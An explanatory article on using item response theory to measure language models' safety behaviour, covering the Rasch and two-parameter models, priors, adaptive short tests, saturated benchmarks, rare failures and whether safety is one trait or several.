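# Item Response Theory for Measuring the Preferences and Alignment of AI Models

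## Item response theory and its use on language models

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for analysing tests. An answer on a test depends partly on who gives it and partly on the question, and IRT estimates both contributions together from a table of answers. It places test-takers and questions on the same scale. Psychologists and educational testers developed it in the mid-twentieth century, and testing organisations use it to build or score exams such as the TOEFL, the GRE and the SAT. Over the past decade, researchers have applied it to language models, at first to measure what the models can do and more recently how they behave, such as how readily they refuse harmful requests.

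When IRT is applied to language models, the test-taker is the model. An item is one question or prompt whose response is scored, and a pass is any response the scorer counts as 1. IRT estimates a position for each model, written θ (theta). This position is a latent trait, meaning that it is not observed directly and can only be inferred from the pattern of passes and failures.

### Two models with the same score

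Here is an invented response matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each item. A dash means the model never received the item.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | 67% |
| B | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

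A and B each passed two of the six items, so a leaderboard would rank them equally. A passed only items that C, D and E also passed, and failed item 3, which C and D passed. B passed item 5, which C, D and E all failed. On this very thin evidence, B stands well above A. The percentages don't show this because an average counts every item equally, even though some are harder than others.

Giving every model the same items would help, but it is often impractical. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, point out that most of the real table of results is empty because no model is tested on every benchmark. Even a full table can mislead if some of its items are bad. The paper reports that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of mathematical reasoning, contain errors such as wrong answer keys. Removing those questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from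 ninth to second among eleven models.

### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The simplest IRT model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each test-taker a position θ and each item a difficulty b. The probability of a pass is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose θ equals the item's difficulty b has a 0.5 chance of passing. The chance is 0.73 when θ is one unit above b, and 0.88 when it is two units above. The difference θ − b is the logarithm of the odds of a pass, so distances on the scale are measured in logits. The Rasch model is also called the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL, because each item has a single parameter.

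This model suits the problem in the table because an item's difficulty cancels when we compare two models' odds of passing it. The ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂) for every item. We can therefore compare A with B even though they share no item, provided that other models (here C, D and E) link all the items to one scale.

Under the Rasch model, if language models take the same items, the number each one passes contains all the information about θ in its responses, and it makes no difference which items it passed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, proves a converse. If the chance of a pass depends only on θ − b, and the raw total is a complete summary, then the curve must be logistic and the model must be Rasch's. Anyone who reports a benchmark average as a full account of a language model's ability is therefore relying on the Rasch model, usually without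 having checked that it fits.

On safety benchmarks it does not seem to. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested it on eight of them and rejected it on all eight, because some items separated the models far more sharply than others. They and most other researchers in this area therefore use the two-parameter logistic model (2PL), which adds a discrimination a to each item:

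P = σ(a(θ − b)).

If an item has discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0.5, a model at θ = 1.5 passes it with probability σ(1.5 × 1) = 0.82, and a model at θ = −0.5 passes it with probability σ(1.5 × −1) = 0.18. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the same two models would pass with probabilities 0.62 and 0.38, and a single response would be much weaker evidence of which model produced it.

Discrimination can be negative, which means that better models fail the item more often. This is usually a sign that something is wrong with the item. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a case from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The item with the most negative discrimination asked why demand for rentals fell, and the answer marked correct was a rise in demand for better housing. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response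 Theory*, fit the 2PL to six safety benchmarks with a constraint that keeps every item's discrimination above zero, so a miskeyed item would at best show up as one with very low discrimination.

Under the 2PL, the estimate of θ depends on which items a model passed. Suppose two models take the same four items, all of difficulty 0, two with discrimination a = 0.5 and two with a = 2. The first model passes only the two items with a = 0.5, and the second passes only the two with a = 2. Both score 50%, but the values of θ that make their responses most probable are −0.86 and +0.86. The estimates differ because they depend on the sum of the discriminations of the passed items, which is 1 for the first model and 4 for the second.

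A three-parameter model (3PL) adds a minimum probability of passing, to allow for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Refusing a request is not much like guessing among four options, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the extra parameter improved the fit on one of their eight benchmarks by a common criterion and on none by a stricter one.

Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, list three assumptions behind most IRT models. The first is that the chance of a pass never falls as θ rises. The second is that a single trait is enough to describe the test-takers. The third, local independence, is that among test-takers with the same θ, the response to one item doesn't help predict the response to another. Human test-takers can violate local independence because they learn and tire during the test. A language model that receives each prompt in a fresh conversation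 carries nothing over between items, but items that share a template or a source text can still violate the assumption.

### Estimating everything from one table

The analyst has to estimate θ, a and b from the response matrix, since none of them is known in advance. The estimates depend on each other, because judging how hard an item is requires knowing how good the models that failed it were, and judging the models requires knowing how hard the items were. Estimation is still possible because there are many more responses than unknowns. Fifty models and a hundred items yield 5,000 scored responses, while the 2PL has only 250 unknowns, two for each item and one for each model.

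The usual method, marginal maximum likelihood, estimates the a and b values before the θs. It treats the θs as draws from a distribution, normally a bell curve, and averages over that distribution, so no individual θ appears in the calculation. It then finds the a and b values that make the observed table most probable. With those values fixed, it estimates each model's θ from that model's own row. Statisticians generally avoid searching for all 250 numbers at once to make the table most probable because, as Sijtsma and Junker explain, the item estimates can remain inaccurate even as the number of test-takers grows.

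This last step normally uses a prior, a distribution that expresses which values are plausible before any responses come in. The standard prior for θ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because four responses are weak evidence, this prior pulls the two estimates in the four-item example above toward the middle, from −0.86 and +0.86 to about −0.5 and +0.5. It has a larger effect on a model that passes all four items, which would otherwise have no finite estimate because a higher θ always makes a perfect record more probable. With the prior, that model's estimate is 0.93. Many current models pass nearly every item of some safety benchmarks, so their exact positions near the top of the scale depend heavily on the choice of prior.

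Priors on the item parameters also matter, and they matter more for language models than for people because there are so few models to calibrate on. Human calibration samples often run to thousands, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models, and Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 for two of their six benchmarks. In a small sample, every model above some ability level may pass an item and every model below it fail. Without a prior, the estimate of that item's discrimination, a, then grows without limit.

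Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the size of this problem. They randomly split their models into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Without priors on the items, 28% remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. With priors, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. Even with priors, then, a quarter to a third of the best items' apparent discrimination came from which models happened to be in the sample. The effective sample size may also be smaller than 192, because the usual estimation methods treat test-takers as independent draws from a population, and 36 of these models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

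### Where zero is

The 2PL depends on θ and b only through a(θ − b). Adding 10 to every θ and every b changes no predicted probability, and neither does doubling every θ and every b while halving every a. For example, the model at θ = 1.5 has a 0.82 chance of passing the item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. After the doubling and halving, the model is at θ = 3, the item has a = 0.75 and b = 1, and the chance is still 0.82. The data therefore cannot determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Analysts set them by convention, usually by giving the models in the calibration sample a mean θ of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

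A θ of 0 on a safety scale therefore means about average for the models in the fit, not neutral, acceptable or safe enough. If someone adds twenty very cautious models and recalibrates on the same convention, the average rises, and an older model previously at 0 gets a negative θ although its behaviour has not changed. Spagliardi and colleagues similarly caution that item difficulty and discrimination are specific to the models tested. Scales from separate fits have unrelated zeros and units until someone links them, typically through items or models that appear in both.

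Stanford AIMS Lab compares the θ scale to temperature in degrees Celsius, where differences are meaningful but 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. The comparison works best for the Rasch model. In the 2PL, a one-unit gap in θ corresponds to *a* logits, where *a* is the item's discrimination, so the gap is 1.5 logits on the item above and 0.5 on a less discriminating one. The models keep the same order on every item, but the difference in their log-odds varies.

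### How precise an estimate is

Some items narrow down θ much more than others, and the same item can be useful for one model and nearly useless for another. Fisher information expresses this. For a 2PL item it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P = 0.5, so an item is most informative about models whose θ is close to its difficulty. The item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 provides information of 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56 at θ = 0.5 and 2.25 × 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.34 at θ = 1.5. At θ = 3.5, where a model passes the item 99 times in 100, it provides only 0.024. We would need 23 such items to learn as much about that model as we learn from one item about a model at θ = 0.5.

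Given local independence, information adds up across items, and the standard error of θ is the inverse square root of the sum. Sixteen copies of this item (sixteen different prompts with the same a and b) would give a standard error of 0.33 for a model at 0.5, 0.43 for a model at 1.5, and 1.6 for a model at 3.5. The last error is larger than the spread of the whole population. A saturated benchmark has the same problem, because the top models pass almost all of its many items, which therefore provide hardly any information about those models. An adaptive test tries to avoid this problem by giving each model the item with the most information at the current estimate of its θ.

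When the estimate uses the standard normal prior, the formula that Spagliardi and colleagues give adds 1 to the summed information, which lowers the standard error at θ = 3.5 from 1.6 to 0.85. The responses are the same, so all of the extra precision comes from the assumption that models this far from the mean are rare. The formula also treats a and b as known exactly. Because a is squared, a discrimination that is 30% too high inflates the information at the item's own difficulty by 69%. An error of that size is entirely possible with the small samples available for language models.

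### Ability, propensity, preference and alignment

In education, θ is called ability, and papers on language models have kept the word even where it fits badly. Spagliardi and colleagues, for instance, call θ "latent safety ability", though refusing a harmful request is mostly not a matter of ability.

The distinction is easiest to see in how developers make the models. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, describe two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text and picks up most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers use human-written examples and human feedback to make it follow instructions and behave as they want. Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to change how the model responds to harmful or sensitive requests. It need not remove the knowledge behind a harmful answer, so a model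 that refuses to explain how to make a poison may well still be able to explain it.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, where more always helps performance, from propensities, which are systematic tendencies in behaviour that can be too strong as well as too weak. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Human testing has a similar divide between ability tests, which measure a person's best performance, and personality tests, which measure typical behaviour.

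A preference is narrower than a propensity. It is an ordering of options, none of which has to be correct, that shows in a model's choices or in what it reports when asked. For example, a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry is an ability, and how often it explains that chemistry to people who ask is a propensity. If the model regularly picks a poetry task over a chemistry task when offered both, that is evidence of a preference.

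Alignment is harder to classify. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat value alignment as one of many propensities, while Romero and colleagues like the word "propensity" partly because it is less loaded than "alignment". It seems cleaner to treat alignment as a relation between what a model tends to do and what some group of people wants it to do. On that view, a response matrix can't measure alignment by itself, because it records only the model's behaviour and someone has to supply the standard for judging it. None of these terms requires a claim about a model's inner life. Ye and colleagues use psychological words for language models only to mean systematic patterns in their responses.

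### From Thurstone to language systems

The idea of a hidden scale with random error goes back to Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 modelled how people judge which of two stimuli has more of some quality. The probability of preferring one depended on the distance between the two on that scale. Sijtsma and Junker call this model the most important probabilistic predecessor of IRT. It compared stimuli with each other and had no θ for the person judging. Frederic Lord's 1952 model compared a person with an item. It already had difficulty and discrimination parameters, but its curve was based on the normal distribution instead of the logistic used in the 2PL. Rasch's model followed in 1960. Allan Birnbaum published the two- and three-parameter logistic models in 1968, and they became popular largely because they were easier to compute.

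Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, believed they were the first to use IRT in natural language processing. They applied it to textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They took 180 sentence pairs in two sets of 90, collected answers from nearly a thousand online workers for each set, and discarded items that did not fit, which left 124. People with the same number of correct answers often received different values of θ, and some people received lower values than others who had fewer correct answers.

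Lalor and colleagues then tested an LSTM, a type of neural network that was standard at the time. On the easier entailment items it was 96.5% accurate, but those items were so easy that its θ was only −0.133, slightly below the average worker. On the harder contradiction items its accuracy was only 78.9%, but its θ was 1.777, above about 96% of the workers. They had calibrated their items on people, so these θ values show how the LSTM compares with people, which most recent θ values do not. Later researchers calibrated on the responses of other AI systems, which is far cheaper, and used the results to study leaderboards and shorten capability benchmarks. Large fits to safety benchmarks first appeared in 2026.

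### What counts as a pass

Someone has to choose what counts as a pass when a model responds to a harmful request, whereas this is already settled for a mathematics question. Truong and colleagues left safety evaluation out of their roadmap because the "correct" response depends on context and values.

Safety evaluations usually score a refusal, or a response that a judge considers safe, as 1. This changes what the 2PL parameters mean. A high θ means that a model refuses often, and a difficult item is a request that even fairly cautious models go along with, whether or not it is intellectually hard. Spagliardi and colleagues include WMDP, a biology benchmark where knowing the answer could help someone build a weapon, so they score a correct answer as unsafe. A model can therefore get a high "safety ability" on that benchmark by being bad at biology.

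The scoring method also affects the results. Spagliardi and colleagues count a response as 1 only if a judging model puts it in the highest safety category, so a mild lapse and detailed harmful instructions both score 0. The benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use include AdvBench, which scores responses by matching text, and HarmBench, which uses a language model as the judge. A weak model that answers a harmful request with harmless nonsense might fail a text match for refusal phrases but pass a judge that checks for harm.

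A high θ on harmful requests also does not show that a model can tell them from harmless ones. A model that refused every prompt would get the highest possible estimate on a benchmark of harmful requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues follow the benchmark in scoring an answer as a pass, so the same model would get the lowest possible estimate.

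## Safety as a position on a scale

In 2026 two groups of researchers fitted the 2PL to large sets of safety results. Spagliardi and colleagues published first, in June, and covered six benchmarks. They took the responses for four benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines several safety tests. They ran the other two, both multiple-choice, on 29 models themselves in a day for about $100.

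| Benchmark | Contents | Models | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Adversarial prompts in 314 risk categories | 82 | 5,694 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Dialogues in which people try to provoke harmful responses | 77 | 1,000 |
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests | 77 | 400 |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions in seven safety categories | 29 | 11,435 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | A quick screen covering five areas of harm | 77 | 100 |
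| WMDP (biology) | Multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to bioweapons | 29 | 1,273 |

Each benchmark is fitted separately, so a model tested on all six has six values of θ. Its θ on HarmBench, for example, gives its position relative to the other 76 models tested on that benchmark.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues followed in August. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The team collected its own responses, so its table has fewer gaps. Of the 192 chat models, 169 have complete responses on all eight benchmarks, which contain 5,255 items. Five of the benchmarks consist of harmful requests. The others cover over-refusal, health questions where the context determines what is harmful, and truthfulness. The team also fitted each benchmark separately and found that the eight resulting θs do not reduce to one overall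 level of safety.

An item that every model passes, or every model fails, does not help distinguish between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore dropped such items, which together with unanswered ones came to 188. This is sensible for comparing models, but it would also exclude a harmful request that every model complied with, which would be the most alarming item on a benchmark.

### The top of the scale

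One argument for using IRT here is that it can separate models that raw scores cannot. Anthropic Red Team is close to saturation, since 67 of the 77 models tested on it handled more than 95% of the items safely. Spagliardi and colleagues report that the θ values of these 67 models still range from 1.19 to 6.06, so models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can be almost five units apart on the θ scale.

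But the raw scores already separate those two models. On 1,000 items, 0.957 means 43 failures and 0.999 means one. The scores look close because percentages compress differences near 100%. Converting each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), spreads them out to 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8 without any item parameters. Much of the spread in θ probably comes from the same effect. θ also hardly changes the order of the models. On all six benchmarks, its rank correlation with the raw score is at least 0.97, where 1 would mean identical orders.

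The harder cases are models with two failures, one or none, whose estimates lean on the standard normal prior. From the formulas that Spagliardi and colleagues give, the estimate is the value of θ at which

θ = Σ aⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) − Σ aⱼ over the failed items.

The first sum is the number of failures that the 2PL predicts at θ across all the items, with each failure weighted by the item's discrimination. The second is the weighted number of failures that occurred. If the discriminations are around 1, the 2PL predicts about seven failures for a model with one failure and an estimate of 6.06. The prior causes this mismatch, because it makes a θ of 6 so improbable that the estimate is well below the value that best fits the responses.

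To see how much this can matter, suppose all 1,000 items have discrimination 1 and difficulty −1.88, which puts a model with 43 failures at 1.19. The table gives the estimate of θ without a prior and with normal priors of two widths.

| Failures in 1,000 items | No prior | Prior with standard deviation 2 | Prior with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 3.26 | 2.94 |
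| 1 | 5.02 | 4.29 | 3.51 |
| 0 | No finite value | 4.83 | 3.71 |

With 43 failures, the choice of prior makes almost no difference. With one failure, it moves the estimate by up to 1.5 units, which is more than the difference between the estimates for one failure and five under any of these choices except the first. (The real items vary in difficulty and discrimination, which is how the published estimates can reach 6.06.) In this example, the information from the responses at the no-prior estimate roughly equals the number of failures, so a model with one failure has a standard error of about 1. Four items exactly at its level would have been as informative as all 1,000 items.

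Chance can also easily add or remove a single failure. A model that fails two such prompts in a thousand on average will have no failures on about 14% of thousand-item tests and at least four on another 14%. Judges make mistakes too, and models accessed through an API do not always give the same response to the same prompt. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same services again, the score changed on a median of 2.8% of the items in Do-Not-Answer, one of their sets of harmful requests.

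Unlike the raw score, θ also depends on which items a model failed, but we need a check from outside the benchmark to know whether this ranks the top models correctly. For capabilities, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used training progress as this check in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They calibrated the 2PL on 102 models and followed six others through pre-training, during which performance should normally improve. With 100 items per benchmark, the rank correlation between their estimates and training progress was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that uses IRT to choose a fixed subset of items.

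Safety has no comparable natural order, because newer models aren't necessarily safer. Spagliardi and colleagues checked that their fits reproduce the share of models that pass each item, but they used the same data for both the fit and the check. So the evidence doesn't establish that a model at 6 on Anthropic Red Team is safer than a model at 4.

### Small cohorts and sharp items

In a small group of models, luck often makes an item look more discriminating than it is. Suppose six models have θ at −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the top three pass an item of difficulty 0 while the bottom three fail it. The probability of this result is 0.14 if the item's discrimination is 1, 0.38 if it is 2, 0.84 if it is 5 and 0.99 if it is 10. Larger values always fit better, so only a prior can limit the estimate. Yet among 400 items with difficulty 0 and a true discrimination of 1, about 55 would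 produce this perfect split by chance.

The log-normal prior that Spagliardi and colleagues use, with a median of 1, would give the item in this example an estimate of about 1.55. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also use a log-normal prior on discrimination, along with a normal prior on a quantity that combines discrimination and difficulty. These priors made the estimates for their sharpest items much more stable between halves of the cohort and changed most of the other parameters little. The drawback is that a prior pulls the estimates for truly sharp items toward the middle, along with those for items that only look sharp by chance.

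The remaining error matters most when researchers use the estimates to select items, because the highest estimates are often inflated by chance.

Adding models reduces the uncertainty of the item parameters, but slowly. In simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the uncertainty was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents, so halving it from a cohort of 192 models would take 768 models. The uncertainty was also smaller when each response was a probability instead of a 0 or 1. Evaluators might therefore get more precise estimates from a small cohort by giving each model the same prompt several times and recording how often it refuses.

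Discriminations may not be worth estimating with cohorts of this size. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, compared IRT models on 22 datasets and 172 language models. The 2PL predicted held-out responses no better than the simpler Rasch model, probably because there were too few test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the Rasch model, but that result depends on the criterion. The Rasch model was better on seven of their eight benchmarks by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. These results are compatible because items can differ a great deal in discrimination even though 170 or so models are too few to measure each item's discrimination well.

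### How an adaptive test works

For their adaptive test, Spagliardi and colleagues adopted the procedure of Hofmann and colleagues:

1. Start with an estimate of θ = 0.
2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate, and give the model the item with the most.
3. Score the response as 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe).
4. Re-estimate θ from all the responses so far, together with the prior.
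5. Return to step 2 until the model has taken a set number of items.

Suppose the pool contains only four items, and the model responds safely to the first one it receives and unsafely to the next two. The test would proceed as follows.

| Item given | Information at current θ | Response | New θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| a = 2, b = 0 | 1.00 | Safe | 0.52 | 0.75 |
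| a = 1.5, b = 1 | 0.50 | Unsafe | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| a = 2, b = 1.5 | 0.31 | Unsafe | 0.24 | 0.62 |

After the safe response, the estimate rises and the test moves to a harder item. After the first unsafe response, an item with a difficulty near 0.31 would be ideal, but the pool has none. The choice is between an item that is too hard and one that is too easy (a = 1.5, b = −1). The hard one is slightly more informative, but it still provides little information because a model at 0.31 would probably fail it.

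A small item pool also makes adaptive testing less effective. In their roadmap, Truong and colleagues describe an adaptive test on a version of AIR-Bench with 4,985 items. It needed about 31 items to reach a reliability of 95%, meaning that 95% of the variance in the estimates reflected real differences between models. Random selection had not reached that level after 50 items. But adaptive selection did worse when it could draw on only 1% of the items.

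### Where adaptive selection wins and where it fails

Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and gave the ten models a short adaptive test. They compared the test's ranking of the ten models with their ranking by raw score on the whole benchmark. They repeated this for 70 to 100 random choices of the ten models and averaged the rank correlations. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a correlation of 0.90. The last column gives the better of two random baselines with the same number of items.

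| Benchmark | Items needed | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | Not reached at 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Using only six items shortens AIR-Bench by 99.9%. In the ICML version of the paper, Spagliardi and colleagues gave the reduction as 99.7%, or about 17 items, so the exact number depends on the details of the procedure. Most of the reduction doesn't depend on IRT. With 38 items, a reduction of 99.3%, the correlation was 0.94 for the adaptive test and 0.93 for random selection. AIR-Bench is so repetitive that almost any few dozen items will put the models in roughly the right order.

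A correlation of 0.90 among ten models still leaves room for mistakes. Swapping two models three places apart and leaving the other eight in place gives a correlation of 0.89. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) asked how far apart two models must be on a full capability benchmark for a short test to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. They compared 32 models of similar size using 25 items from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. The models had to be at least five percentage points apart, and 51% of the pairs were within five points of each other. Once the tests had about 250 items, selecting items at random was competitive with the other selection methods.

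The IRT-based methods failed most clearly on SafetyBench. At 19 items they reached about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random selection, but they then stalled while random selection rose to 0.90 at about 556 items. Small-sample error is a likely cause, because only 19 models were left to calibrate more than 11,000 items after ten were set aside. It can't be the whole explanation, since adaptive selection stayed slightly ahead on WMDP, which had the same number of models. The selected items may also have covered too narrow a range of difficulty. A fixed subset drawn equally from four bands of difficulty reached 0.91 at 3,000 items, compared with 0.82 for a similar subset without that constraint.

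Spagliardi and colleagues suggest predicting the benefit of adaptive selection from how much the discriminations vary relative to their mean. Adaptive selection should help more when a few items discriminate much better than the rest. The rule is unreliable on their own data, because adaptive selection clearly helps on SimpleSafetyTests, which has the least variation. The two benchmarks with the most variation, WMDP and SafetyBench, are also the two with only 29 models, where estimation error alone would spread the discriminations out.

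The two safety studies seem to disagree about HarmBench. Spagliardi and colleagues found no gain over random selection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. Rankings based on the adaptive items correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. The studies may disagree because the later one had more models to calibrate on, used 296 HarmBench items instead of 400, and mainly measured error in the estimated score rather than the order of the models.

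The advantage in the later study also shrank as the test got longer. It fell to 4–21% at 25 items, and by 50 items random selection matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection did better on a combined score for all eight, where random selection needed about 55 items to match the adaptive test's result with 25.

A fixed short test gives every model the same items, which makes results easier to compare and the test easier to reuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three 25-item tests, one for each trait they found across the eight benchmarks. Compared with random items, these tests improved the rank correlation with the full result most for truthfulness, from 0.67 to 0.83. The improvement was smaller for strictness in refusing, from 0.90 to 0.94, and very small for harm that depends on context, from 0.87 to 0.89.

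Random selection is competitive outside safety too. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared methods on 70 benchmarks of text, multimodal and agent tasks. On the 44 text benchmarks, scores from random subsets differed from the full score by 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.7 for tinyBenchmarks. But random selection occasionally draws a subset that is much too easy or too hard. Because language models tend to pass and fail the same items, such a subset shifts all their scores in the same direction, and testing more models doesn't average out the error. Ling and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing many random subsets and keeping the one on which a few trial models scored closest to their average on a larger pool. A shared shift affects scores more than rankings, so careful selection is more useful when the score itself matters.

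### Calibrating on older models

In these experiments, the test models came from the same pool as the calibration models. But when an evaluator tests a new release, the calibration models are older and may behave differently from it.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, simulated this on seven capability benchmarks. They calibrated an IRT-based method from tinyBenchmarks on 30 models and used it to select a tenth of the items. When the calibration and test models were alike, its estimates of the full score were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for random items. When they calibrated on models from the weaker half and tested on the strongest 30%, the IRT-based method's error rose to 3.7 points, compared with 3.1 for random items. Some methods that did not use IRT had errors above 10 points.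 Testing on a model family absent from the calibration did much less harm, with errors of 2.1 points for the IRT-based method and 2.7 for random items.

This suggests that models performing at a new level are a bigger problem than models from an unfamiliar developer, though nobody has run the same experiment on the safety benchmarks discussed here. In a post about their paper, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that future models will need their own calibration. That weakens the economic case for short tests. Calibration requires running many models on the full benchmark, so short tests save money only if evaluators reuse the item parameters for a long time, but the parameters become less trustworthy the longer they are in use.

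### Rankings and rare failures

The studies above judge a short test by how well it reproduces the ranking of models or the score from a longer one. But for some harms, the main concern is whether a model ever complies. A model that gives usable instructions for a nerve agent once in a thousand requests could be dangerous even if it ranks near the top for safety.

Adaptive tests are badly suited to finding such a failure because they choose the items that give the most information at the model's estimated level. Suppose almost every model refuses a particular dangerous request, so the item has a difficulty of −4, and its discrimination is 1. For a model at θ = 1, the 2PL puts the chance of a refusal at 0.993, and the item's information is only 0.007. An item with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 1 has an information of 0.25. The adaptive test would choose almost any other item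 first, so it would miss the failure if this model complied with the request. The failure would barely affect the full ranking either, since one more failure on AIR-Bench lowers a model's score by less than 0.02 percentage points.

Short tests also cannot rule out high failure rates. If a model responds safely to all n prompts in a random sample, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The limit is 39% for six prompts, 11% for 25 and 0.3% for 1,000. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

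Even those limits hold only for prompts drawn at random from the relevant kind of request. An adaptive test picks its items deliberately, so any conclusion about the items it skipped relies on the 2PL's predictions of the model's responses from θ. Those predictions are worst for isolated failures on requests that the model should easily have refused. Short tests are more useful for frequent checks during development, to catch broad changes in behaviour quickly. To find rare failures, evaluators still need large numbers of prompts, including some written to provoke such failures.

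## Whether safety is one trait or several

So far, each benchmark has had its own θ. Spagliardi and colleagues did not check their six scales against each other because they think safety benchmarks cover different kinds of harm and do not measure a single competence. If they are right, an overall safety score combines separate traits.

The dimensionality of a response matrix is the number of separate traits needed to explain it. Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this number for safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three traits across eight benchmarks. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found more than one within HarmBench alone. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, concluded that safety is mainly one trait.

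### Factors and multidimensional IRT

Factor analysis models the correlations among many scores as the result of a few hidden variables, called factors. Suppose models' scores on two benchmarks correlate at 0.6. If each score has a variance of 1, the total variance is 2. An eigenvalue is the amount of that variance along one direction. It is 1.6 for the direction in which both scores rise together and 0.4 for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. A single factor therefore captures 80% of the variance.

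A correlation of −0.6 gives the same two eigenvalues with their directions swapped, so two benchmarks that rank models in opposite orders still lie on one dimension, at opposite ends. Two benchmarks need separate dimensions when their scores are nearly unrelated.

Multidimensional IRT applies the same idea to individual responses. Each model has several traits, and each item has a discrimination for each trait:

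P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + c).

The constant c determines how easy the item is overall. With one trait, this is the 2PL with c = −ab. Suppose an item has a₁ = 1.5, a₂ = 0.5 and c = −0.5. A model with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1 passes it with probability 0.62, and a model with θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 1 passes it with probability 0.18. If another item has the same c but a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 1.5, the two probabilities swap. A one-trait 2PL with positive discriminations cannot produce this reversal, because the model with the higher θ is more likely to pass every item.

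In an exploratory fit, every item may depend on every trait. The axes are then arbitrary, and the analyst rotates them to make them easier to interpret. In a confirmatory fit, the analyst decides beforehand which items belong to which trait.

### Three factors across eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the eight θs of each of 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors group the benchmarks as follows.

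| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmark scores responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Learned similarity score; classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

Strictness is almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01 between the factors, but it correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm.

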